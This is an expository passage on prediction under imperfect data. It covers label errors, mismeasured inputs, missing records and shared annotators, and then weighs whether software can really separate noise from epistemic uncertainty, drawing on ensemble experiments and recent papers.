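Label errors that are equally likely in every case are also the mildest kind. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) describes errors that depend on the true class or on the individual case as more realistic. For example, coders might miss half of all sepsis cases with a low temperature and none with a fever. If the true risks are 30 percent for the cold patients and 20 percent for the feverish ones, the model will learn 15 and 20 percent, so even its ranking of the two groups will be wrong. For label errors of this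 kind, *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that no method can guarantee an error below a floor proportional to the noise level, however large the sample. Both that paper and *Label Noise* (2024) find that ordinary training, which ignores the label errors, comes close to the best possible guarantee, but only because no algorithm can guarantee much better without information about those errors.

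If analysts know the error rates, they can reverse the formula. With a miss rate a and a false-alarm rate b, the true risk is

p = (p̃ − b)/(1 − a − b)

where p̃ is the learned risk. With both rates at 5 percent, a learned risk of 5.9 percent correctly becomes 1 percent. But an analyst who believes that the rates are 3 percent will get 3.1 percent, and one who believes that they are 7 percent will get −1.3 percent, which is impossible. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) distinguishes two doubts here, one about the form of the errors and one about their rates. More records from the same coders settle neither. Someone has to check a sample of labels against a better source.

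Even a perfect correction works only on average. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a disease that affects 10 percent of patients and a test that misses one case in ten. Only 1 percent of patients get a wrong result, but they could be any of the 91 percent who test negative. The paper calls this a "lottery of mistakes" and proves that the expected number of unforeseen mistakes depends only on how likely each label is to be wrong.

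They propose flagging doubtful predictions. They use the assumed error rates to generate many plausible versions of the correct labels, train a model on each, and record how often the models get each patient's label wrong. A doctor could then set aside the predictions that are most often wrong. The theory assumes the error rates are correct, and the flags are less reliable if they aren't.

### Mismeasured inputs

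Take again a recorded input x = x⁰ + ε, the true value plus an error. If the outcome depends on the true value and the error adds no information about it, x⁰ takes the place of the missing feature in the law of total variance:

Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|x⁰) | x] + Var(E[Y|x⁰] | x)

The first term is the noise that would remain with a perfect instrument. The second term arises because patients with the same reading have different true values. This second term counts as aleatoric uncertainty, although a better instrument would reduce it.

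The error also weakens the apparent effect of the feature. "Classical" error averages zero and is unrelated to the true value. For a straight line with this kind of error, *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) gives the standard result that the learned slope is the true slope times σ²/(σ² + σ²ε), where σ² is the variance of the true values and σ²ε is the variance of the errors. Suppose Y rises by 2 for each unit of x⁰, the noise variance is 4, and the true values and errors are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 0.25. The learned slope is then 1.6 and the apparent noise variance is 4.8.

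A slope of 1.6 understates the effect of x⁰, but it is the best slope for predicting outcomes from these readings. A patient whose reading is 2.5 above the mean probably has a true value only about 2 above it, because extreme readings are partly due to error. The best forecast for this patient is 4 above the mean outcome. Using the "corrected" slope of 2 would give a forecast of 5 and would be less accurate on average.

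The slope becomes a problem when the instrument changes between training and deployment, as the following figures for the same example show.

| Readings in training | Readings in deployment | Slope in use | Mean squared error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 2.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Noisy | Noisy | 1.6 | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Exact | Noisy | 2.0 | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| Noisy | Exact | 1.6 | 4.16 | 4.00 |

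A model trained on exact readings makes forecasts that are too extreme when it is applied to noisy ones. If it is instead trained on noisy readings and applied to exact ones, its forecasts are too close to the mean. For a true value 3 above the mean, for example, the forecast is 4.8 when it should be 6. If a hospital buys better instruments but keeps the same model, the error still falls from 4.80 to 4.16, but it could fall further with a model suited to the new readings, and the noise variance the model reports will stay at 4.8.

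Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, studied such changes for the logistic models common in medicine. In simulations with a million patients, they kept the population the same and varied only the precision of the predictor measurements. These changes made the predicted risks miscalibrated, in some scenarios badly enough that the model might no longer be clinically useful. They also describe how using a model can itself change the measurements. Once doctors know that body weight matters, they may weigh the patients they worry about and ask everyone else for their weight. How weight is measured then depends on the likely outcome, which was not the case in the training data.

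Luijken and colleagues conclude that consistent measurement matters most, and that error-free inputs are hardly ever feasible in clinical practice and may even be undesirable. Correcting for measurement error therefore matters mainly when measurement differs between training and deployment. *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019) describes a realistic case in which a study uses error-prone measurements to save money, but doctors will later have the true values. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that correction requires knowledge of the error distribution, and that it removes bias but makes the estimate more variable. According to Gruber and colleagues, researchers have hardly explored how much correction is best for prediction.

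Measurement error can also mislead people who want to interpret a model. If the example includes a second feature that has no effect on Y, is measured exactly, and has a correlation of 0.6 with x⁰, the slope for the mismeasured feature falls to 1.44 and the second feature gets a slope of 0.34. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists as a misperception the idea that measurement error can only weaken effects and never create them. The forecasts are still the best linear ones from those readings, but anyone who reads the slopes as an explanation will credit the second feature with an effect it doesn't have. As the error grows, the mismeasured feature becomes useless, and the model approaches one without it.

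### Missing cases

Let R be 1 if a patient's record is complete and 0 otherwise. Most standard software drops incomplete records by default, a practice that statisticians call complete-case analysis. The model then learns

P(Y = y|x, R = 1) = [P(R = 1|y, x) / P(R = 1|x)] × P(Y = y|x)

The fraction compares the share of complete records among cases with outcome y to the share among all cases with the same x.

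Suppose the features include a blood test, and doctors order it more readily for patients who look ill in ways the file does not capture. Among patients with a true risk of 20 percent, 90 percent of those who develop sepsis have a test result on file, but only 45 percent of the others do. In this group, 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 54 percent of the records are complete. A model trained only on complete records therefore overestimates the risk by a factor of 0.9/0.54, or 1.67, and learns a risk of 33 percent. A larger sample from the same hospital would not correct this error.

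Dropping incomplete records, known as complete-case analysis, leaves the learned relation unbiased exactly when completeness is independent of the outcome among cases with the same x. Statisticians usually classify missing data differently. Data are "missing completely at random" if missingness depends on nothing in the data, "missing at random" if it depends only on observed values, and "missing not at random" if it also depends on the missing values themselves. Gruber and colleagues point out that "missing at random" is neither necessary nor sufficient for complete-case analysis to be harmless.

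Data don't have to be "missing at random" for the factor to be 1. Nurses might often fail to record very high temperatures because they are busy with the patient. Missingness then depends on the missing value itself, but the factor is still 1 if, at any given temperature, septic and other patients are equally likely to have it recorded. "Missing at random" isn't sufficient either. In the blood test example, missingness depends only on the outcome, which the hospital eventually observes for everyone, so the data are missing at random. Yet the learned risk is 33 percent instead of 20.

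Dropping incomplete records wastes data even when it does no other harm. If each of 50 features is missing for 2 percent of patients, independently of the others, only 36 percent of the records are complete. Machine learning is more prone to this loss than traditional statistics because its practitioners often start with every available feature.

The alternative to dropping incomplete records is imputation, which fills gaps with estimates from the observed values. Statisticians normally use the outcome to help estimate missing values, but in prediction the outcome of a new case is unknown, so values imputed this way give a model information in training that will be unavailable when it makes predictions. Gruber and colleagues suggest using information about how the data came about that helps explain why values are missing, such as records of the collection process.

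Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish two probabilities one might want to predict. The first is the risk given the observed values alone, and the second is the risk given both those values and which values are missing. In their example of head injuries, a patient who can't say whether they take blood thinners is more likely to have a brain injury, so the missing answer helps predict the risk.

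In the blood-test example, 33 percent is the correct risk for patients who had the test, as long as doctors keep ordering it in the same way. For patients with the same underlying values who did not have it, the risk is 0.02/0.46, or 4.3 percent. A complete-case model is therefore right for new patients with complete records, whatever caused the gaps in the others' records, and wrong for the rest. To cover everyone, analysts can train a separate model for each pattern of gaps. They can also fill every gap with the same constant, if the model is flexible enough to treat the constant as a sign that the value is missing. Both methods approach the best prediction given the pattern, whatever causes the inputs to be missing. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values, instead estimates the risk without regard to the pattern. It requires data that are missing at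 random, or a somewhat weaker condition.

Catoire and colleagues also compared methods on 678 patients of a trauma centre in Bordeaux, 147 of whom had severe injuries. Oxygen status was missing for 33 percent of the severely injured and 14 percent of the others, so a missing value was itself informative about severity. They scored the methods by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, for which lower is better. Separate models for each pattern of missing values scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with added indicators of missingness 0.299. Predicting 21.7 percent for every patient, the overall share of severe injuries, would have scored 0.170. Only the separate models beat this, and only barely, so the comparison is weak evidence for choosing among the methods. The simulations support the theory better, because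 the separate models came close to the best achievable error in all five scenarios.

Recent methods for neural networks follow both routes. *Deep learning with missing data* (2025) uses the pattern of missing values as an input to the prediction. *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (2026) trains imputation and classification together. It proves that the ideal version of this method draws missing values from their true distribution and yields the best possible classifier. A network trained on a finite sample only approximates this ideal.

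A model that uses the pattern of missing values also depends on the habits that produced it. If the hospital begins to give everyone the blood test, the complete-case model will still predict 33 percent for patients whose risk is now 20 percent. Catoire and colleagues call this "missingness shift" and give the example of pulse oximetry, which staff may at first skip for patients who look stable but later perform routinely. They did not test how much harm such a shift does.

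Sometimes whole cases are missing from the data, and nobody can count them. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that most image collections are quota samples: their makers choose the classes, then gather whatever pictures are easiest to find. Adding more pictures found in the same way does not make the collection representative, and pictures held back for testing were selected in that way too. The argument is convincing for average accuracy, which depends on the mix of pictures a model will meet. They also claim that dataset bias is unsolvable, which is too strong for the relation between picture and label. If selection depends only on what the picture shows, the factor is 1 and the relation stays the same, although the model may have few examples of some kinds of picture.

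### Labels from the same annotators

The usual calculations treat each label as an independent draw. That is roughly right if thousands of volunteers label one picture each. But medical images need expert labelers, and a few experts may label thousands of images each. Experts differ in how readily they see a disease and in how consistent they are, so labels from the same expert share that expert's tendencies and are not independent.

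Suppose ten radiologists label 10,000 scans, assigned to them at random, and mark 20 percent as diseased on average. Their individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance selection of scans gives the overall share a standard error of 0.4 points, and the chance selection of radiologists adds another of 5/√10, or 1.6 points. Labeling a million scans would reduce the first error to 0.04 points but leave the second at 1.6. Only more radiologists would reduce the second error, and an analysis that assumes independent labels would leave it out.

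If the data include who labelled each scan, a model can estimate these differences and so reduce the apparent noise, but it needs enough labels from each annotator. Gruber and colleagues add that letting annotators choose their own images can bias the model. If the strictest annotators prefer chest scans, for example, the model will underestimate how common disease is in the chest.

Giving each image to several annotators helps only if analysts keep the individual votes. Many keep only the majority label, so a scan on which three of five experts see a tumour gets the same label as one on which all five do. Gruber and colleagues recommend training on all the votes. They also warn against relying on one agreement rate for a whole dataset, because a prediction depends mostly on training cases similar to the new one, and annotators may disagree about those cases in particular.

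### When the recorded value is enough

A sceptic could reply that prediction doesn't require true values, because a model that fits this year's data will predict next year's just as well if both contain the same mistakes and gaps.

The reply is largely correct for inputs, as with the thermometers that always read half a degree too high. A slope of 1.6 is the right one for noisy readings, and 33 percent is the right risk for patients whom doctors chose to test. For outcomes, the reply is correct only about what gets recorded. If 10 percent of patients develop sepsis and coders get 5 percent of labels wrong, a forecast of 14 percent will match the share coded as septic next year but overstate the share who fall ill.

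Sometimes the goal is to predict the recorded value itself, errors included. A hospital's finance department that forecasts payments needs the billing codes, mistakes included, because insurers pay by the code. An online shop may want to predict which star rating a customer will click. A statistical office that replaces clerks with a model may want the codes the clerks would have chosen, so that its figures stay comparable with earlier years. Predicting the record is not enough when analysts use it as a proxy for something else. One system, for example, used the cost of medical care to represent patients' need for it. Costs reflect the care that people received, so a perfect forecast of costs can still understate the needs of patients who received too little.

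A useful test is whether the user would change a decision if they learned that a record was wrong. A doctor would, but the finance department would only if the insurer also noticed the error.

### When a learned relation carries over

Even someone who wants only the recorded value needs the process behind the records to stay the same. Let Z stand for everything that affects the outcome but is not among the features. The relation that a model learns is an average over Z:

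f(y|x) = Σ f(y|x, z) f(z|x)

where the sum runs over the values of Z. Gruber and colleagues use this formula to work out when a relation is "transportable", meaning that it holds in deployment as it did in training. One sufficient condition is that both factors on the right stay the same. If Z adds no information about the outcome once x is known, f(z|x) may change freely, and only f(y|x) itself has to stay the same. Neither condition requires the same mix of inputs.

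In the first example, a photographer trains a classifier on photos of animals from European cities, mostly cats, dogs and pigeons, with some elephants and giraffes from a zoo. She then uses it to label her safari photos. Here x is the photo, Y the annotator's label and Z the true species. The annotators saw only the photos and did not know where she took them, so the species could affect the label only through the photo. Other annotators would presumably label similar photos in the same way. The relation between photo and label therefore carries over to the safari, even though elephants are much more common there than in the training data.

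The result assumes unlimited data. In practice, the classifier has seen few elephants, so its estimates for them are uncertain, and it has seen no zebras. The result also concerns the annotators' labels, not the animal's true species. Annotators are equally likely to label a blurred photo of a dog or jackal "dog" whether it comes from Munich or the Serengeti, even though the animal is almost certainly a dog only if the photo comes from Munich.

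The second example is predicting star ratings from product reviews, which may leave out some of the customer's reasons. Suppose half of the customers who write "does the job" received their parcel late and give two stars without mentioning the delay, while the other half give four. The model learns to predict the average, three. If the shop then fixes its deliveries, the same words will go with four stars. The fix changes f(z|x) but not how ratings depend on text and delivery, and training on more of the old reviews would not have prevented the error.

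Adding delivery times to the features would solve this problem. In principle, analysts could keep adding variables that affect the outcome until the relation is the same in every setting. Gruber and colleagues describe this approach but concede that it has little practical value, because people rarely know all the relevant variables and can measure even fewer. They consider it useful as a reminder that finding the relevant variables takes knowledge of the subject.

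## Whether noise and model uncertainty can be measured separately

Many software tools attach two figures to each prediction, one for noise and one for epistemic uncertainty. In principle, a hospital with an uncertain forecast could add a blood test if most of the uncertainty is noise, or collect more records if most of it is epistemic. The epistemic figure has proved useful for choosing which cases to label next, but both figures are unreliable as measurements, and researchers disagree about what they should measure.

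### How software splits uncertainty

The most common method is to train several models for the same task, called an ensemble. In a "deep ensemble", analysts train one neural network design five or ten times on the same data and vary only the random starting weights and the order of the training cases. In Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, they train a single network and switch off a random selection of its units for each prediction.

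For a yes-or-no outcome, each member of the ensemble predicts a probability p. The entropy of that prediction, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a predicted probability p is 1 when p is 50 percent and 0 when p is 0 or 100 percent. The software averages the ensemble members' predictions and takes the entropy of that average as the total uncertainty. It takes the average of the members' entropies as the noise, and subtracts this from the total to get the epistemic part. The epistemic part is zero if all members predict the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart, so researchers often call it disagreement.

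Suppose two models predict a patient's risk of sepsis, one at 10 percent and the other at 90. The average is 50 percent, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's entropy is 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152, or 0.469 bits. The software therefore reports 0.469 bits as noise and the remaining 0.531 bits as model uncertainty.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total (bits) | Reported as noise | Reported as epistemic |
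|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 15% | 25% | 0.722 | 0.711 | 0.011 |

Variance can replace entropy, and usually does when the outcome is numerical. Each ensemble member then predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances counts as noise, and the variance of the means counts as epistemic uncertainty. This is the law of total variance again, with the ensemble member in place of the missing feature. For the models that predict 10 and 90 percent, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.16 is epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic share is therefore 64 percent, compared with 53 percent when measured with entropy.

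The two parts add up to the total for any set of models, however inaccurate, so their sum is no evidence that the first part measures noise. If every model in the set predicts 50 percent for a patient whose true risk is 5 percent, the software will report one bit of noise and no epistemic uncertainty, although the true noise is 0.286 bits.

### Definitions that conflict

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists nine ways researchers have defined or used the two terms, some of which contradict each other. Its main example, shown in the third row of the table, is a learner that has ruled out every probability except 0 and 100 percent after training. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining models, but near its minimum if it means the number of models that still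 fit the data, because only two are left. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much training data lies near the new case, which the example does not give enough information to calculate.

A learner who considers every probability from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible has ruled out nothing, yet has a disagreement of only 0.279 bits. The figure makes more sense as the amount the learner expects to learn from the next label. One label tells this learner rather little, but it would be enough for a learner who only had to decide between 0 and 100 percent.

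Researchers also define noise in conflicting ways. Suppose the true relation is curved and the analyst fits straight lines. Some researchers define noise as the error that the best model in the chosen family would still make, so the misfit counts as noise. Others define it as Var(Y|x), so the misfit counts as model uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues report that Hüllermeier and Waegeman favour the second definition because an analyst can reduce the misfit by choosing a richer family. Software in effect uses the first, since the fitted noise variance includes the misfit.

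*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) attributes some of these conflicts to the choice of loss function. One proposed axiom requires epistemic uncertainty to stay the same when the range of plausible probabilities shifts without changing width. When a range of 45 to 85 percent shifts to 30 to 70 percent, the entropy-based figure falls from 0.043 to 0.039 bits, while the variance-based figure stays at 0.013. The entropy-based figure changes because it is derived from the logarithmic loss, under which a given gap between probabilities matters more near 0 or 100 percent. On this view, the axiom is a requirement on the loss function, and choosing the logarithmic loss means rejecting the axiom.

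### One bit that more of the same data cannot remove

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data would remove, while software measures it as disagreement. Robin Young of Cambridge proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the definition and the measure can contradict each other.

The proof uses two kinds of case, A and B, and one hidden toss of a fair coin. All the training cases are of kind A, and each label comes from its own independent coin toss. Every B case has the label 1 if the hidden toss came up heads and 0 if it came up tails. The task is to predict the label of a B case.

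The best possible forecast is 50 percent, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Anyone who knew the hidden coin could predict the label with certainty, so none of this bit is noise, and by the standard measure all of it is epistemic. But a million more A cases would carry no information about the coin, so by the textbook definition the bit is not epistemic, even though a single B case would remove it.

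A hospital is in a similar position if all its files are on adults, it wants to predict how children react to a drug, and adults' reactions are no guide to children's. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how the data are collected. The usual two kinds of uncertainty then become three: noise, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. If a tool reports a single epistemic figure, the hospital cannot work out from it whether it needs more files of the same kind or files from a different source.

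The construction is extreme because the training data contain no B cases. If they contained even a small share, enough data would remove the uncertainty, but the amount needed can be large. Suppose that the labels of B cases match the hidden coin only 90 percent of the time and that one training case in 10,000 is of kind B. By Young's formula, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains, on average, after 7,800 cases.

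New data can even turn noise into epistemic uncertainty. If two fair coins land independently, knowing the first does not help predict the second, so relative to the first coin, the one bit of uncertainty about the second is all noise. If a sensor then shows whether the coins match, anyone who knew the first could work out the second. That bit of uncertainty is now epistemic, although the best forecast without seeing either coin is still 50 percent.

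Young also tested whether ensembles can detect this kind of uncertainty. With B labels that match the hidden coin 90 percent of the time, the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.531 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on simulated data from this problem. Their disagreement fell from 0.333 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because every network learned to forecast 50 percent, which has the lowest expected loss. The software would report the whole bit of uncertainty as noise. Comparing the forecasts with outcomes would not reveal the mistake, because across many hidden coins, half of the labels are 1.

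Ordinary ensembles, trained on a single dataset, have a different problem. The data do not determine what a network predicts for B cases, so its predictions there depend on its random starting weights. For linear models with more parameters than training cases, Young shows that doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the variance between ensemble members, whatever the true uncertainty is. In simulations with 60 parameters and 20 cases, this formula had a median error of 1.9 percent.

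These results concern predictions for cases unlike any in the training data, which is where people most want a warning. They do not show that disagreement is equally misleading for familiar cases.

Young anticipates the objection that nobody takes the textbook definition literally, and that most researchers mean "reducible by some data or other". Young replies that common practice relies on the literal definition. For example, researchers often validate a measure of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, and at least one widely used method has this shrinkage built into its formula.

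### Starting from a decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) think that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cannot cover all the quantities researchers care about. They find that researchers use "aleatoric" for the spread of the training data, the spread of the test data, the average entropy of a model's plausible versions, and the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training. Any of these can differ from the others.

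A coin of unknown bias shows how far estimated noise can be from the true noise. If every bias is equally plausible, the average entropy is 0.721 bits, and software would report this as noise. But even unlimited tosses will leave one bit of uncertainty about the next toss if the coin is fair, and none if it has two heads. The figure of 0.721 is correct on average over all possible coins, but it is a poor estimate for a particular coin, and improving it takes many tosses of that coin.

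Their alternative starts from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. It defines uncertainty as the loss a person expects, given their beliefs, from the action that looks best to them. This expected loss is the variance when the action is to name a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy when the action is to state a probability and the loss is logarithmic. The choice between an epistemic share of 53 percent and one of 64 percent therefore need not be arbitrary, because it depends on how much loss different errors cause.

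The approach also works for decisions that neither formula fits. Suppose that missing a case of sepsis has a loss of 10 and treating a patient without sepsis has a loss of 1. For a patient with a 20 percent risk, the expected loss is 2 without treatment and 0.8 with it, so the doctor treats and the uncertainty is 0.8.

The blood test divides these patients into two equal groups, with risks of 5 and 35 percent. The doctor would leave the low-risk group untreated, with an expected loss of 0.5, and treat the high-risk group, with an expected loss of 0.65. The average is 0.575, compared with 0.8 without the test, so the test reduces the uncertainty by 0.225. But if the loss from missing a case were 100 units, the doctor would treat both groups, the average loss would stay at 0.8, and the test would not reduce the uncertainty. The test would reduce variance or entropy by the same amount in both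 situations.

An analyst can value more training data in the same way. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part of uncertainty as the expected fall in uncertainty after unlimited new data. That fall depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for collecting the data, so the analyst has to specify all three.

Since nobody has unlimited data, they recommend estimating how much uncertainty would fall with a realistic amount of new data. But the analyst must simulate those data before collecting them, usually with the same model whose uncertainty is in question. If the model simulates the new data inaccurately, the estimated fall in uncertainty will also be wrong.

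### The defence of the distinction

Hüllermeier and Waegeman defend the distinction on practical grounds. Machine learning is now used in applications with safety requirements, and a single probability does not show whether a 50 percent forecast is based on thousands of similar cases or none. For example, the first and third rows of the table both have a total uncertainty of one bit, but in the third row at least one model is badly wrong, and one or two labels would show which.

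Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier replied to the critics in a 2026 paper, *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning*. As Alamri and colleagues summarize it, the paper treats the split as relative to a stated setup, which specifies whether the amount of data, the features or the family of models may change. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. On this view, the failures that critics report are "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" and don't invalidate the distinction.

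An experiment by Alamri and colleagues shows that what counts as noise can depend on the choice of model. They simulated a two-class problem with a curved boundary, so that they knew the true probabilities, and trained neural networks of increasing width on 20,000 cases. Networks with only one or two hidden units gave predictions that were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have reduced this excess uncertainty, so it would normally be classed as noise, but wider networks removed it.

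With only 200 training cases, widening the networks eventually made them overconfident because they nearly memorized the data. Their reported uncertainty kept falling as they widened, but their predictions were closest to the truth at an intermediate width. In a related experiment, adding data made an overconfident network both more uncertain and more accurate. So a fall in reported uncertainty is not evidence of a better model.

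The defence succeeds for the concepts. Young's construction does not refute it, since the hidden bit is irreducible relative to A cases and reducible relative to B cases, and both statements are clear. The defence is much weaker for the figures that software produces, because someone who reads "0.5 bits epistemic" usually cannot tell which changes the figure allows for. Even when the setup is clear, experiments are needed to check whether an ensemble estimates the right quantity.

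### Simulations with a known answer

Jiménez and colleagues tested ensembles on simulated data, where they knew both the true curve and the true noise. This is the simulation in which ten networks smoothed out a rapid oscillation and their noise estimates included the misfit. To measure how much the predictions varied, the researchers drew 20 separate datasets from the same process and trained ten networks on each. They used the variance of the predictions across these 200 networks as the reference. It combines the variance due to the choice of dataset with the variance due to random differences between training runs.

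All members of a deep ensemble learn from the same dataset, so the ensemble can capture only differences between training runs. Its estimates of model uncertainty were therefore too low on average across the test cases.

| Method | Epistemic variance, 100 training cases | Epistemic variance, 500 training cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (200 networks) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
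| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

The deep ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance with 100 cases and just under a third with 500. Training each member on a random 60 percent of the data, which should mimic drawing new datasets, did not help. The reference variance is also an incomplete measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it leaves out any error that all 200 networks share.

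The last three rows show Bayesian methods, which are meant to find all the network weights that are plausible given the data. Two of them overstated the variance by factors of roughly 30 to 100, which Jiménez and colleagues attribute to a failure to learn the curve. They advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds, but that advice does not suit these two methods, at least as the researchers configured them.

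The noise estimates became more accurate with more data. For the deep ensemble, the average distance between the estimated and the true standard deviation fell from 0.24 with 100 cases to 0.12 with 500. Most of the improvement came in the smooth, noisy part of the curve. With 500 cases, the ensemble still overstated the noise where the curve oscillates.

The curve was deliberately difficult, so the researchers repeated the test on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, with the logarithm of trip duration as the outcome. They divided the trips into 100 separate sets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each. The resulting reference variance was about 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from differences between training runs. The estimate from a deep ensemble trained on 1 percent of the trips was 0.0083, about two thirds of the reference variance.

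Noise was far larger than epistemic uncertainty in this application. The ensemble estimated the noise variance at 0.122, so the missing 0.0046 of epistemic variance would have raised the total by less than 4 percent. The omission hardly affects the range of likely travel times, but it matters more to someone who uses the epistemic figure to choose which trips to study.

The ensemble's noise estimate is also very close to the "true" value, only 0.0004 above it. Nobody knows the true noise of taxi trips, so the researchers estimated that value with five networks of their own, trained on all 1.2 million trips. If the records lack a feature that affects travel time, both estimates count its effect as noise, and they will agree however large that effect is.

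### Two figures that move together

If estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty measured different things, some cases should score high on one and low on the other. Kirchhof and colleagues report a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh that compared the two estimates for twelve image classification methods. Their rank correlation was between 0.8 and 0.999 for every method. At 0.999, sorting the images by estimated noise gives almost exactly the same order as sorting them by estimated epistemic uncertainty.

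The noise and epistemic estimates could be highly correlated even if the split works, because blurred or unusual images may be both ambiguous and hard to learn, which would make the true quantities correlated too. The benchmark's other results are harder to explain this way. The noise estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting images unlike the training data, which is supposed to be a task for epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimates also predicted disagreement among human annotators about as well as the noise estimates did.

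Part of the problem is that a small ensemble cannot produce certain combinations of the two figures, whatever its members predict, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Suppose two models predict 5 percent on average, so that the total uncertainty is 0.286 bits. They disagree most if one predicts 0 percent and the other 10 percent. The average entropy is then half of 0.469, or 0.235 bits, which leaves 0.052 bits for disagreement, so at most 18 percent of the total uncertainty can be attributed to a lack of knowledge.

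With ten models, disagreement can make up a larger share of the total. If nine predict 0 percent and one predicts 50 percent, the average is again 5 percent, but the noise figure is only 0.1 bits and the disagreement is 0.186 bits, or 65 percent of the total. In general, with N models, the impossible combinations of noise and disagreement all have a noise figure below 1/N bits. Christensen and colleagues prove where the boundary between possible and impossible combinations lies for two classes, and support their conjecture for more classes with simulations.

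The limit affects confident predictions, and large networks make many of them. The researchers trained ensembles of image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters, withholding three of the ten classes in each dataset to serve as unfamiliar images. As the networks grew, they became more accurate and better at detecting the unfamiliar images, but the epistemic share of their reported uncertainty fell to about 20 percent. The noise figure was often better than the epistemic figure for detecting unfamiliar images.

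The networks had still not been trained on the three missing classes, so the falling epistemic share is a poor measure of how much they had left to learn. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the arithmetic limit is only part of the explanation. They also cite a 2025 hypothesis by Kirsch that a large network itself behaves like an ensemble and averages out differences that would otherwise appear between networks. Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share again but required more computation.

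### Choosing which cases to label

The best evidence that the split is useful comes from active learning. The first two rows of the table of model pairs both have a total uncertainty of one bit, so a rule that picks the most uncertain case to label ranks them equally. A rule that picks the case where the models disagree most chooses the second row, where a label helps show which model is better. In the first row, both models predict 50 percent, so a label gives no reason to favour either one. In the second, they predict 10 and 90 percent, so a positive label raises the weight of the higher prediction from one half to 0.9, and the forecast for the next such patient rises from 50 to 82 percent.

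Bickford Smith and colleagues compared the two rules on active-learning problems from their earlier work. Models improved faster when disagreement determined which examples to label. This result agrees with the 2022 labelling experiment by Nguyen and others.

The result is puzzling at first because, in these experiments, total entropy tended to estimate the long-run reduction in uncertainty better than disagreement did. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that disagreement works because it approximates how much an analyst will learn about the model's parameters from the next label, which is what an analyst who picks a few cases at a time needs to know. They found that disagreement tracked this short-run gain more closely than the long-run reduction in simple simulations with an exact solution, but they do not claim that it always will.

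Success in active learning thus shows that disagreement can rank cases usefully, but not that 0.5 bits of disagreement means 0.5 bits of missing knowledge. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) raise a similar doubt about the standard tests in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. Researchers usually judge epistemic scores by how well they guide active learning or detect unfamiliar inputs, but the optimal strategies for those tasks differ from the scores in common use. A score could therefore do well on these tasks while measuring epistemic uncertainty poorly, or the reverse.

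Disagreement is not always the best guide for choosing labels. A label can provide a lot of information about a model's parameters without improving the predictions that matter, for example if it concerns a type of patient the hospital rarely sees. Bickford Smith and colleagues report better results from rules that directly target the predictions of interest. Young derives a corresponding formula, which takes a label's information about the unknown relation and subtracts the part that would be redundant once the outcome of interest is known.

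### An error that every model shares

All these tests assume the data are correct. In the simulations, the researchers wrote the process that generates the outcomes, so no coder or instrument could introduce a mistake. In the taxi study, the reference networks learned from the same trip records as the ensemble. The image benchmarks score predictions against recorded labels. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that the data used for evaluation may be imperfect, but none of the experiments examines what happens to the two figures when training and test data contain the same error.

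Every network in an ensemble trained on the hospital's billing codes will learn a risk close to the recorded 15 percent, not the true 20. Even if the networks' predictions varied by as much as the standard error, 0.18 percentage points, the disagreement would be about 0.00002 bits. The software would report 0.61 bits of noise and practically no epistemic uncertainty.

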